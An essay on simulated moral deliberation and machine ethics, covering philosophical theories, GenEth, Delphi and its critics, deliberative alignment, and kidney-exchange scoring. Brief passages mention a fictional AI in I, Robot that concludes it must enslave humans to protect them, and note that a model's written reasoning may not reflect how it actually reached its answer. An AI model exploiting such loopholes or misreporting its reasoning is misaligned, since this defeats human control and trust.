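# Simulated deliberation and human-machine models of moral choice

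## What it means to simulate moral deliberation

Moral deliberation is the weighing of reasons, alone or with others, to reach a moral judgement. Simulated deliberation is a computer process that imitates this weighing or substitutes for it. Some researchers build their simulations from formal agents, which are small programs that revise sets of sentences or numbers according to fixed rules. Others use language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and produce text in reply to a prompt. In a human-machine model, people and a machine each contribute part of the reasoning that leads to a moral judgement.

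An everyday case helps to distinguish these. A nurse is offered a two-year post at a badly understaffed clinic abroad. Her widowed father is frail, lives ten minutes from her and has no other children. She has to decide whether to go. Jean-Paul Sartre described a similar wartime case, in which a student in occupied Paris asked him whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or join the Free French in England. Sartre doubted that reasoning could answer such a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) uses the student as a recurring example. It defines reasoning as explicit thinking in which someone, responsibly guided by an assessment of the reasons, tries to reach a well-supported answer to a well-defined question.

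On that account, before the nurse weighs anything, she has to notice what matters morally, which includes her father's dependence and the patients at the clinic but probably not the weather there. She may then state these considerations as general principles (only children should stick by an isolated parent; people should help those in dire need when the sacrifice is modest) and find that the two conflict. She may also look for comparisons and ask whether leaving is more like accepting a military posting or abandoning someone. She can't just add up points, because a feature that decides one case may count for less in another. A simulation usually covers only some of this. Noticing is the easiest part to leave out, because whoever writes the prompt or codes the case has already picked out the relevant facts.

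Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, call deliberation practical in two senses: its subject is action, and it moves the person who deliberates to act. A program that prints "stay" answers the question of what to do, but the nurse still has to make up her mind. Human-machine models help her do that. A program might ask her questions or point out a consideration she has missed. If her father and a cousin join the discussion, it might draft a statement that all of them can accept or reject.

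People can reach agreement without moral deliberation. Estlund (1993), in *Who's Afraid of Deliberative Democracy?*, points out that people who care only about getting what they want also deliberate, persuade one another and cooperate. For Estlund, deliberative politics is distinctive because participants apply their judgement to moral and political questions, whereas strategic agents look for the best means to ends they already have. The legal scholar Frank Michelman, whose distinction Estlund reworks, described the outcome of strategic politics as "a vector sum in a field of forces". If a father and daughter settle on one year abroad because each gives up half of what they wanted, they have struck a bargain, possibly a good one. Similarly, a simulation whose agents drift to the midpoint of their starting positions models bargaining or averaging rather than moral deliberation.

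### Studying moral reasoning and producing judgements

People build these systems for two purposes, and a system that does well at one can be useless for the other. The first is to study how moral reasoning works, for instance what makes someone give up a principle, or when a divided group comes to agree. The second is to produce judgements for somebody to act on.

Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, argues that building moral machines is a way to study morality, because anyone who turns a moral idea into a program has to spell out what the idea took for granted. Even "do no harm" presupposes a capacity to recognise harm. A programmer has to decide whether the nurse harms her father by leaving or only fails to prevent his loneliness, and in doing so discovers that the principle leaves this open. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins objected in 2019 that people do not reason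 by applying ethical theories, so we learn little about human morality from a machine that does. Stenseke replies that the objection applies to machines built on ethical theory alone and doesn't rule out models that include more of what human morality depends on. That seems right, though the modeller still has to show which parts of human reasoning the model has captured.

The attraction of producing judgements is that machines might judge better than people do. The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few human beings live as moral saints but that a robot could. Stenseke points out that calling a machine morally superior requires a measure of moral superiority, and people disagree about whether one exists. Stenseke also notes that people who accept verdicts they cannot check are taking a leap of faith. The philosopher Shannon Vallor adds that people who hand over their moral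 decisions may lose the skill of making them. In a large study from 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that participants disliked machines making morally relevant decisions in medicine, law and war, even when the results were good. That finding predates the everyday use of chatbots, and it concerns what people will tolerate rather than how well machines judge.

The two aims are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that how people characteristically work through a quandary can reveal as much about their moral outlook as the verdict they reach. Someone who wants the right answer therefore has a reason to study the reasoning. Still, "she should stay" does not follow from "a simulated group agreed that she should stay" without a further argument.

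### Likeness, procedure and correctness

A simulation can succeed or fail by three standards: likeness to real deliberators, conformity to an ideal procedure, and correctness of the verdict.

Likeness is the easiest to test, because researchers can compare the program's behaviour with that of people. They still have to choose what to compare. Simulated nurses might decide to stay exactly as often as real ones, but for reasons no real nurse would give. Matching final answers therefore doesn't show whether the simulated nurses' decisions change when real nurses' would, and in response to the same arguments.

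Judging by procedure means asking whether the reasoning met the norms of good reasoning, which people often fail to meet. Many can offer no defence of their moral intuitions. People's judgements about hypothetical cases also shift with the order in which they hear them, even among professional philosophers. A program that models people faithfully may therefore be a poor adviser. For example, it might advise the nurse to stay if it has just considered another case about neglected parents, and to go if it has just considered one about famine. More data cannot settle whether to judge a program by its likeness to people or by its procedure, because reasoning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, is a normative concept. Evidence that people consistently think in some odd way may show what moral reasoning is like, or it may show that they fail to reason in those cases.

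Reflective equilibrium is the best-known ideal for a single reasoner. A person reaches it by adjusting particular judgements and general principles until they fit each other. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025) traces the method to Nelson Goodman, who proposed it for logic in the 1950s, and to John Rawls, who named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The nurse might be sure that a friend did wrong by leaving a sick parent for a better salary, and adopt the principle that children must never leave a dependent parent. Then she sees that her principle also condemns a doctor who leaves such a parent to fight an epidemic. She can narrow the principle or change her mind about the doctor, and she keeps making such adjustments until her judgements and principles no longer conflict. In the "wide" version, she also tests her principles against background theories. The philosopher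 Richard Brandt objected that the method might be no more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Verbal descriptions of the method have been too vague to settle such disputes, which is one reason some philosophers now study it with formal models.

For groups, the nearest practical counterpart is the mini-public. Organisers select citizens at random, inform them about an issue, let them discuss it and ask for their considered view. A town might convene one to decide whether to pay for carers, so that people in the nurse's position are free to leave. In a deliberative poll, the organisers also survey the members before and after this process to see how their opinions changed. Mini-publics are useful to simulation researchers because they are attempts at a good procedure and leave a record of what real people concluded.

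Correctness seems to be the most important standard and the hardest to apply, because moral dilemmas have no established answers to check against. Researchers can substitute the verdict of a majority or a panel of experts, but then they are again measuring likeness, this time to the majority or the panel. Easy cases help a little, since a program that approved of leaving the father without food would plainly have failed. But passing that test is weak evidence that the program would be right about the hard case, where the nurse has arranged decent care for her father and he would still be lonely.

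### What the outcome of deliberation is worth

Philosophers have given three reasons to care what a deliberation concludes, and each requires something different of a simulation.

On the boldest view, ideal deliberation makes a judgement right. Ideal observer theory applies this view to a single mind. According to Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Roderick Firth argued in 1952 that applying an ethical term to something means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact, among other perfections, and Firth accepted that any plausible account of such a being would be "a partial description of God". On the versions that Kawall (2006) defends in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, if it is right for the nurse to go, it is right because the observer would approve, so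 the observer does not merely detect a rightness that was already there.

One objection is that nobody can know what an omniscient being would approve of. Kawall replies that people need only predict the observer's reactions, which they can do without sharing its point of view, just as they can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. The theory is also an account of what rightness consists in, and it does not require anyone to deliberate by pretending to be omniscient. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to build the observer. No computer has the observer's knowledge, so a builder could offer the program only as a predictor of the observer's approval. To show that it predicts well, the builder would need cases where the observer's reaction is already known, and those are mostly cases where people are confident without the program.

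Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an eighteenth-century ancestor of the ideal observer, is more like an ordinary person. Smith thought that people learn to see their own conduct as others see it, notice that actual onlookers are often biased or ill-informed, and so imagine one who is neither. Ben-Moshe warns against stopping at a spectator who fairly applies a society's own standards. In a slaveholding society, such a spectator may count only the slaveholders as people whose interests matter. Only a spectator without that limit can judge the standards themselves. A modeller can make the same mistake when choosing whose views to include in a simulation.

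The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, thinks that no one can determine whether a moral norm is valid by reasoning alone. Kant's categorical imperative, the demand to act only on principles one could will as universal law, seems to let each person test norms in private. Habermas objects that Kant assumed everyone can imagine themselves in everyone else's situation. When people understand themselves and the world differently, they have to test a norm together. His discourse principle (D) therefore states that a norm can claim validity only if everyone it concerns could agree to it as participants in a practical discourse, a discussion decided by reasons alone. The principle of universalisation (U) gives participants a rule for arguing, which is that a norm is valid when everyone concerned could jointly and freely accept the foreseeable effects of its general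 observance on each person's interests and values.

Habermas holds that agreement helps make a norm valid, whereas it only indicates that a factual claim is true. Agreement on a norm must rest on reasons, so a bargain in which each side pursues its own advantage does not qualify. The test applies to general norms, such as "only children must stay near a dependent parent". Whether this particular nurse sees herself as a carer or an aid worker is, for Habermas, a question of self-understanding, which calls for a different kind of discussion.

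Simulated discourse fits awkwardly into Habermas's theory. He calls each individual's yes or no "nonsubstitutable", which counts against letting a program say yes on someone's behalf. But he words both principles in terms of what people *could* accept, which leaves some room for using a simulation to estimate where a real discussion would end. Such an estimate still does not do what Habermas thinks an actual agreement does.

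A more modest answer treats deliberation as evidence, because discussion helps people find a right answer that exists independently of it. Estlund contrasts this position with David Gauthier's view that the outcome of deliberative politics constitutes justice and that no independent standard exists. Estlund prefers to tie deliberation to knowledge and truth. One reason to expect discussion to help comes from Marilyn Friedman, whom Kawall quotes. She argues that people are bad at spotting their own biases and that others often see them at once. A friend might notice that the nurse describes her father's needs only in terms of the burden they place on her. John Stuart Mill valued public service partly because it makes citizens weigh interests other than their own. In *The constitution of deliberative democracy*, Nino reads Mill as concerned with knowledge and impartiality, which Nino takes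 to be what valid moral judgement requires.

This view is the most favorable to machines. If deliberation matters because it is reliable, then a reliable simulation matters too, even if none of its participants is a person. But the simulation must actually be reliable. Friedman's argument depends on other people having different blind spots, and ten copies of one language model may share theirs. If they do, their agreement is little better evidence than a single opinion.

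The remaining answer concerns decisions that bind a group. Joshua Cohen's *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) starts from the ideal of an association whose members justify its terms to one another by public argument among equals. Fabienne Peter's *Deliberative democracy* quotes his view that citizens of such an association regard their institutions as legitimate to the extent that they provide a framework for "free public deliberation". The town needs legitimacy in this sense, though the nurse, who is deciding for herself, does not. A resident who votes against paying for carers and loses may still think the decision mistaken, but having been able to argue her case and hear the replies gives her a reason to accept it. A simulation of the town's residents could forecast the result perfectly without giving her that reason. Someone can hold both this view and the evidential one,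 and Estlund suggests that an epistemic account of deliberation might in time become a theory of legitimacy.

### Machine ethics

Most attempts to give machines moral judgement have not simulated deliberation. They belong to machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines act or judge in morally acceptable ways. Its methods are usually divided into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. This division goes back to Colin Allen and colleagues in 2005, and Allen and Wendell Wallach developed it in their book *Moral Machines*. Top-down methods start from principles that designers write into the machine, bottom-up methods let moral behaviour emerge from learning, and hybrids combine the two.

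A top-down, or rule-based, program applies explicit moral principles. For the nurse's dilemma, these might include a duty to dependent parents, a duty to aid strangers and a rule about which takes priority. A bottom-up program might instead train on thousands of people's verdicts about similar dilemmas and predict the verdict on hers. This is the learning-based approach, though "bottom-up" also covers machines that learn by trial and error, without human verdicts. A hybrid might forbid any option that leaves the father without care and use learned weights to choose among the rest.

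An argument about human reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bears on purely top-down designs. People revise moral theories whose implications they cannot accept on reflection, and any theory faithful to the complexity of moral life will contain conflicts that its priority rules do not cover. Some reasoning beyond deduction therefore seems unavoidable. Learning from verdicts avoids the need to write the theory down, but a predictor can go straight from a description of the nurse's situation to "stay" without weighing her father's claim against that of the patients. It may well predict correctly what most people would say, but the nurse would still not know the reasons for that answer.

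## Machines that follow written principles or learn verdicts

A well-documented example of the rule-based approach is GenEth, a program that derives explicit principles from cases on which ethicists agree. Delphi, a well-documented example of the learning-based approach, is a language model trained on about 1.7 million moral verdicts from ordinary people. More recently, AI companies have trained language models to reason about written principles before they answer, which adds something like deliberation to the rule-based approach.

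### GenEth

Anderson and Anderson (2014) observe that ethicists often agree about particular cases even when they disagree about theory. So instead of writing the principles themselves, they ask ethicists which of two actions is better in each of several cases, and their program, GenEth, searches for a principle that fits all the answers.

These principles describe how duties override one another. Like the philosopher W. D. Ross, the Andersons hold that every relevant duty counts but that a stronger duty can outweigh it. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues 2021), Susan Leigh Anderson objects to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics mainly because they rank duties in a fixed order, so the highest-ranked duty always overrides the others.

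In the worked example, a car can take control from its driver. An ethicist scores each option on five duties, giving a positive whole number for a duty the option satisfies and a negative one for a duty it violates. In one case, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the agreed answer is that the car should take control.

| Duty | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Difference |
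|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collisions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program uses only the last column, which records how much better or worse the preferred option does on each duty. It also stores the same case with the signs flipped, as an example of a comparison the principle must reject.

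The search begins with a principle that accepts every comparison. The program then tightens it until it accepts all the agreed verdicts and none of the reversed ones. In the Andersons' first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicists would leave the driver alone. The options differ only on autonomy, by 2 points, so the program can separate this case from its reverse by requiring that the better option be at most 1 point worse on autonomy. The case of the drifting driver breaks that condition, because taking control is right there even though it is 2 points worse on autonomy. The program therefore adds a second way to qualify, so that an option is preferable if it is at least 1 point better on staying in lane, or if it is no more than 1 point worse on either staying in lane or autonomy.

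After six cases the principle has five clauses. One option is preferable to another if it meets any of them:

- It is at least 1 point better on staying in lane.
- It is at least 1 point better on preventing collisions.
- It is at least 1 point better on preventing imminent harm.
- It is at least 1 point better on the speed limit and at most 1 point worse on imminent harm.
- It is at most 1 point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed limit and imminent harm.

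The six cases did not include a driver who is slightly over the speed limit. The Andersons publish no scores for this case, but suppose that taking control scores 1 on the speed limit and −1 on autonomy, and that leaving the driver alone scores the opposite. Taking control is then 2 points better on speed and 2 worse on autonomy. It meets the fourth clause, and leaving the driver alone meets none, so the car should take over. One of the six cases was a driver speeding to get a passenger to hospital. The differences on speed and autonomy are the same there, but taking control is also 2 points worse on preventing harm. It therefore fails the fourth clause, and leaving the driver alone meets the third, so the car should not take over.

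A small change in the scores can change the verdict. If someone judged the difference on mild speeding to be 1 point instead of 2, taking control would still meet the fourth clause, but leaving the driver alone would meet the fifth, and the principle would rank neither option above the other. If the difference were 0, the driver would keep control. People therefore make most of the moral judgement when they assign the scores.

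GenEth flags a contradiction when an ethicist enters two cases with identical scores and opposite verdicts. If both verdicts are right, the ethicist has to find a feature that only one of the cases has, or decide that a shared feature is stronger in one of them. This exchange makes GenEth a modest human-machine model. It also resembles part of reflective equilibrium, except that in reflective equilibrium people may give up a verdict as well as redescribe the case.

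The Andersons tested the program on 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered the same questions and agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. One was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time; the other four agreed on 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also cases from which the program had learned its principles, so on those the test mostly shows that other ethicists share the project's starting verdicts, which matters because the method depends on consensus. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the program. The most disputed topic was whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment.

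The principles are also easy to inspect, because anyone can trace a decision to a clause and the clause to the cases behind it. Fixed weights on duties, like those researchers have learned from people's choices between kidney patients, would be simpler, but Anderson and Anderson had proved in earlier work that such weights cannot capture how duties interact.

They also think that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. The dilemma of the nurse with the frail father is surely one of these. GenEth could help ethicists see whether they disagree about which features matter, how strongly each is present or how much each should count, but it would not settle whether the nurse should go. The restriction is sensible, though it rules out many cases where people most want help.

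### Delphi

In the same interview, Susan Leigh Anderson criticises AI researchers for trying to reproduce human values. "We can do better than model human behavior," she says. The developers of Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, set out to model what people think is right. Their paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), gives two reasons for learning from examples: AI systems of the time could not apply abstract principles to complicated situations, and scientists who picked general principles would be imposing their own values, since society has not agreed on any. The paper traces the idea to Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements about many cases and look for the principles behind them.

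Jiang and colleagues' training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines several existing datasets into about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Roughly 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, which draws its situations from Reddit forums (including one where people ask whether they behaved badly), the Dear Abby advice column and a set of short stories. Paid crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about these situations, for example that running a blender at 5 am is rude. The total makes the data look broader than they are, because Social Chemistry contains only 292,000 rules of thumb about 104,000 situations. Jiang and colleagues multiplied these by adding context, turning statements into questions and writing negated versions. Hard dilemmas are also scarce in parts of the data. ETHICS, another source, was deliberately built without divisive subjects such as mercy killing.

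To use Delphi, a person types a short description of an action. The model labels the action good, bad or a matter of discretion and adds a phrase such as "it's rude", but gives no reasons.

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was right about 92.8% of situations it had not seen in training. This figure is the average of its scores on open answers (91.2%) and yes-or-no questions (94.3%), both based on crowdworkers' ratings of whether its answers were plausible. On a stricter test, Delphi had to match the original annotators' choice among the three labels. It did so 80.4% of the time, compared with 40.6% for always guessing the most common label.

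OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 82.8% when the researchers showed it thirty examples first. In the later journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples. They conclude that general training does not fully equip a model to predict human moral judgement. But Delphi had trained on more than a million judgements in the same format and from the same sources as the test, and GPT-4 had no comparable preparation. Some of the gap may reflect the annotators' labelling habits. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

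Delphi was good at taking context into account. It scored 88.7% on 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test this, while GPT-3's best score was 75.4%. Delphi called ignoring a friend's phone call rude, but acceptable after a fight with that friend. It called mowing the lawn late at night wrong unless the person lived in the middle of nowhere.

Details that should not matter also changed Delphi's answers. Jiang and colleagues found that it rated practising the drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rated torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel but torturing one "if others don't see it" as okay. Genocide was rated wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs". Users found more cases like these; according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called $15 billion wasteful. Within days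 of the launch the website carried a disclaimer, and visitors soon had to accept terms before asking anything.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that innocuous phrases which usually accompany good actions can flip a verdict, which would explain the jobs example. Someone weighing reasons would ask whether new jobs could justify genocide, but Delphi appears to have learned an association instead. An average score over ordinary test questions can hide this. The problem extends well beyond Delphi. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and report that these evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios.

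Delphi's developers also looked for social bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and with about 6% of those about socioeconomic groups, which included rich people as well as poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. They infer that Delphi distinguishes the world as it is from the world as people want it to be. That is plausible, but the drop also shows that changing one word can greatly affect the measured rate of bias.

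The developers tried two repairs. For Delphi+, they took 78,131 questions that people had typed into the public demo, many of them about race, gender or religion, and paid annotators to correct the answers. Retraining on these cut the 1.3% to 0.7%. The second repair, a hybrid version, adds something closer to reasoning. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", the program writes paraphrases, breaks the sentence into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It adds verdicts from ten moral rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Some of these verdicts conflict, so an algorithm looks for the ones that fit together best and bases the final judgement on them. Users can see which verdicts conflicted. Jiang and colleagues found that the hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on morally charged trick questions and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. As in reflective equilibrium,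 the program gives up some judgements to make the rest coherent, but it never revises Gert's rules.

### The dispute over Delphi

The best-known criticism, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), appeared within weeks of the release. Talat, Blix and colleagues published a fuller version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, in 2022. They object to the whole task of predicting moral judgements from text and call any such model "unsafe at any accuracy".

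Their main complaint is that Delphi's developers present it as descriptive, meaning that it reports what people believe, although it produces moral judgements. Calling an action bad tells people how they ought to behave, whatever the source of the judgement. They add that the diverse training data the developers praise suits a description of what people think but not a single moral outlook, because diverse judgements contradict one another. They also point out that some of the data has little to do with morality. For example, Delphi says "it's bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is sound health advice.

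Jiang and colleagues replied in a 2022 revision of their paper. They claim to do only descriptive ethics, which states facts such as "people think abandoning babies is bad", and not prescriptive ethics, which states that abandoning babies is bad. They accept that some philosophers, including Rawls, have drawn prescriptive conclusions from a method like theirs, but say that doing so would take further argument.

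The distinction is clear, but Delphi words its predictions as moral judgments, answering "it's bad" instead of "people think it's bad". Wording such as "most of the American crowdworkers we asked would call this rude" would fix that, but how people use the predictions matters more. In one demonstration, Jiang and colleagues had Delphi score candidate sentences from a story-writing program so that the program could keep the most morally acceptable ones. The program was therefore using a prediction of what crowdworkers would approve of as its standard for what to write. The critics seem right on this point.

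Talat and colleagues also object to averaging. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average is often close because the ox has a weight that someone can check. They argue that morality has no such answer, and that an average tends to preserve the status quo, such as the prejudices against Roma that most people hold in parts of Europe. The second point holds even if there are moral facts, because an average only helps when people's errors cancel out, and shared prejudices don't. Jiang and colleagues concede that a purely bottom-up model needs principles of justice to correct it.

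Their other main objection is that a model trained on existing verdicts leaves no room for moral views to change through argument. People came to reject slavery, for example, because some disagreed with the majority and pressed the point. Nobody is accountable for the model's verdicts either. The crowdworkers could have defended their own judgements, but they had no control over the new verdicts a model would produce from them. GenEth does better here, since an opponent can dispute a particular clause or the case behind it.

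This argument is persuasive against letting a machine act on such verdicts without appeal, but less so against using a model to study opinion. Surveys leave out debate too, and Talat and colleagues accept that a descriptive tool might be useful if researchers justified it by comparison with surveys and experiments. The public also contested Delphi to some extent by complaining about it, and its developers collected corrections, although the developers decided which complaints to act on.

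Jiang and colleagues are more cautious in the journal article than in the preprint. They describe Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants, mostly educated and white, and say that it is certainly not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions. They leave it to theorists and society to debate whether a better successor should ever give people moral advice.

### Models that reason over a written document

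Neither GenEth nor Delphi writes out considerations for and against an action before judging it. Some current language models do, because their developers train them to consult written principles. In OpenAI's method, called deliberative alignment, a model first answers a range of requests with the relevant safety policy in its prompt and writes out its reasoning. OpenAI keeps the examples that follow the policy well and trains the model on them with the policy removed, so that the model learns to recall and apply it. Further training rewards answers that a second model with access to the policy rates highly. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, a document that sets out the values and priorities Anthropic wants them to have and explains the reasoning behind many of them.

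The model deliberates in the sense that it can weigh one consideration against another before it answers. When asked about the nurse, it might discuss her father's loneliness, the patients at the clinic and her right to decide for herself. It might also identify a conflict between two of its principles. But it takes the document as given. A person seeking reflective equilibrium has a reason to change a principle that leads to an answer that seems clearly wrong, whereas only the company can amend the model's document. The reasoning the model writes out also may not be how it reached its answer.

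### Arvan's trilemma

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that the meaning of moral words is a problem for both programmed and learned morality. A machine told to respect autonomy or avoid harm has to interpret "autonomy" and "harm", and Arvan thinks each way of providing an interpretation fails.

Designers can give a moral principle a strict meaning. They might turn Kant's demand to treat people as ends into a rule against physically harming anyone who is not harming someone else. The machine would then follow the rule even in cases where people would recognise an exception. Arvan gives the example of the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot rescues a man from a car crash instead of a child because the child's chance of survival is slightly lower.

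Designers can also let the machine interpret the words for itself. Ethicists disagree about what their principles mean, and a machine with that much freedom might find a loophole, as the central computer in the same film does when it concludes that it must enslave humans to protect them. Or designers can have the machine learn interpretations from human behaviour, but Arvan expects it would then copy human failings and magnify them with its greater abilities.

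GenEth, which Arvan uses as an example, is open to the first objection. Its clauses are strict once the program has found them, and the driving principle has a gap that six cases were too few to expose. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control and steer back. Taking control does better at staying in lane, which is enough to meet the first clause however much harm it does. Leaving the driver alone does better at preventing harm, so it meets the third clause. The principle therefore ranks neither option above the other. Michael Anderson suggests in the interview that a machine could pick either option when competing duties are closely tied and time runs out. That would be a bad way to settle this case, because the duties are far from balanced. The Andersons say that their principle is incomplete and that more cases would refine it. Entering this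 case would force the program to qualify the first clause, but the program relies on people to think of such cases.

GenEth largely avoids the problem of loopholes because people decide what counts as harm when they score the options. But a car on the road has no time to consult an ethicist, and the Andersons leave real-time scoring to other parts of the system. Those parts would have to interpret "harm" somehow, so the trilemma would apply to them.

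Delphi's failures don't quite match Arvan's description of the third problem. Delphi learned from people's verdicts, and people condemn theft far more consistently than they refrain from it. A machine trained on verdicts should therefore be less likely to steal than one trained on behaviour. Delphi did pick up some social prejudices from its data, as Arvan would expect. But its most alarming answers, such as excusing genocide because it creates jobs, did not copy or magnify a human failing, since hardly any of the crowdworkers would have given them. Arvan is right that learned interpretations are unpredictable, but bad examples are only part of the reason.

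Models that reason over a document seem to face milder forms of all three problems. A flat prohibition may be too rigid for some cases, a broad value such as honesty leaves the model to interpret it, and the model's sense of what honesty requires comes largely from human writing. Explaining the purpose of a principle should help with the first two, since a reader who knows what a rule is for can recognise an exception and is less likely to be misled by a loophole. How well this works still needs to be tested.

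Arvan's own solution is for machines to deliberate as people do. In his view, people imagine different pasts and futures, and they negotiate and renegotiate what a moral requirement means in a new situation. He expects AI to do this more reliably than people because it has more processing power. That power could certainly help a machine imagine more consequences, but it is less obvious that it would help with negotiation, where the other parties have to be able to refuse.

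## Kidney allocation: learning moral weights from people's choices

A healthy person can donate a kidney to a relative whose kidneys have failed, but the two are often incompatible. Kidney exchanges get around this by swapping donors. If a husband cannot give to his wife and a sister cannot give to her brother, the husband may be able to give to the brother and the sister to the wife. With many pairs, finding the best set of swaps is too hard for a person, so exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms.

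A basic algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney, and sometimes several sets tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both. Two patients get a kidney either way, and technical details of the software determine which type B patient goes without.

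Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used ordinary people's moral judgements to break such ties. People supplied both the relevant features and the choices, and the machine turned the choices into scores and applied them to more possible matchings than anyone could search. Delphi, by contrast, learned from verdicts without anyone first listing what was relevant.

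### From choices to scores

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 online workers to name four features of patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty named age as something to consider, and ten named it as something to ignore. The corresponding counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health unrelated to kidney disease. The researchers kept only these three features. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count. The question was also open-ended, so the counts reflect what came to mind. Only nine people named criminal record as something to consider, but more might have endorsed it if asked directly.

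The researchers then gave each feature two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people chose who should get the kidney in every pair, making 8,092 choices in all.

To turn these choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that treats each choice as a contest between two players. Each patient *i* has a positive score *p*ᵢ, and the chance that a randomly selected participant prefers patient *i* to patient *j* is

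*P*(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

In the paper's example, 100 people compare each pair among patients a, b and c. Sixty-three prefer a to b, 72 prefer a to c, and 58 prefer b to c. Only the ratios between scores matter, so a's score can be set at 1. Then b would need a score of 0.59 to match the first result exactly, and c would need 0.39 to match the second. But those scores imply that 60 people would prefer b to c, and only 58 did. Since no pair of scores for b and c matches all three results exactly, the model is fitted to come close to all of them. The fitted scores are 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c, which predict 64, 71 and 59.

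These scores come from the real choices. The last column shows the share of people predicted, using the formula, to prefer the top patient to the one in that row.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Score | Prefer top patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 1.000 | – |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.236 | 81% |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 0.103 | 91% |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 0.070 | 93% |
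| 30 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 0.036 | 97% |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.024 | 98% |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 0.011 | 99% |
| 70 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 0.003 | Over 99% |

The scores measure how widely people agree rather than how much they think is at stake. The top patient scores four times as high as the second because about four in five people would choose the first over the second. Freedman and colleagues point out that this does not mean saving the first is four times as important.

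The scores do capture some trade-offs. The formula predicts that about 60% of people would choose a healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks, but that about two thirds would choose the older patient if the younger one also had cancer in remission.

### What the scores changed

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, ignoring their profiles. Then, among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. If the two type B patients in the earlier example differ only in age, the 30-year-old gets the kidney. The algorithm never reduces the number of transplants to help a favoured patient. The survey had no question about saving one favoured patient instead of two others, so Freedman and colleagues thought it wrong to use the scores to make that choice.

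They compared the standard and adapted algorithms in 20 five-year simulations, in which pairs joined and left every day and half of the planned transplants fell through. Both algorithms matched about 62% of pairs. The standard one matched every kind of patient at about that rate, whereas the adapted one matched the highest-ranked kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked.

Nearly all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs did well under both algorithms. The low priority the public gives a 70-year-old heavy drinker would therefore hurt him little if his blood type were easy to match, but could hurt him a great deal if he had type O.

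The researchers also replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. In principle, this could change who gets a kidney. Suppose one matching saves a patient of the highest-ranked type and one of the lowest, and another saves two patients of the second-highest type. The first matching has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 to 0.472), but the second does under the evenly spaced ones (1.998 to 1.993). In the simulations, the results barely changed. This is reassuring because the sizes of the gaps were the least meaningful part of the scores.

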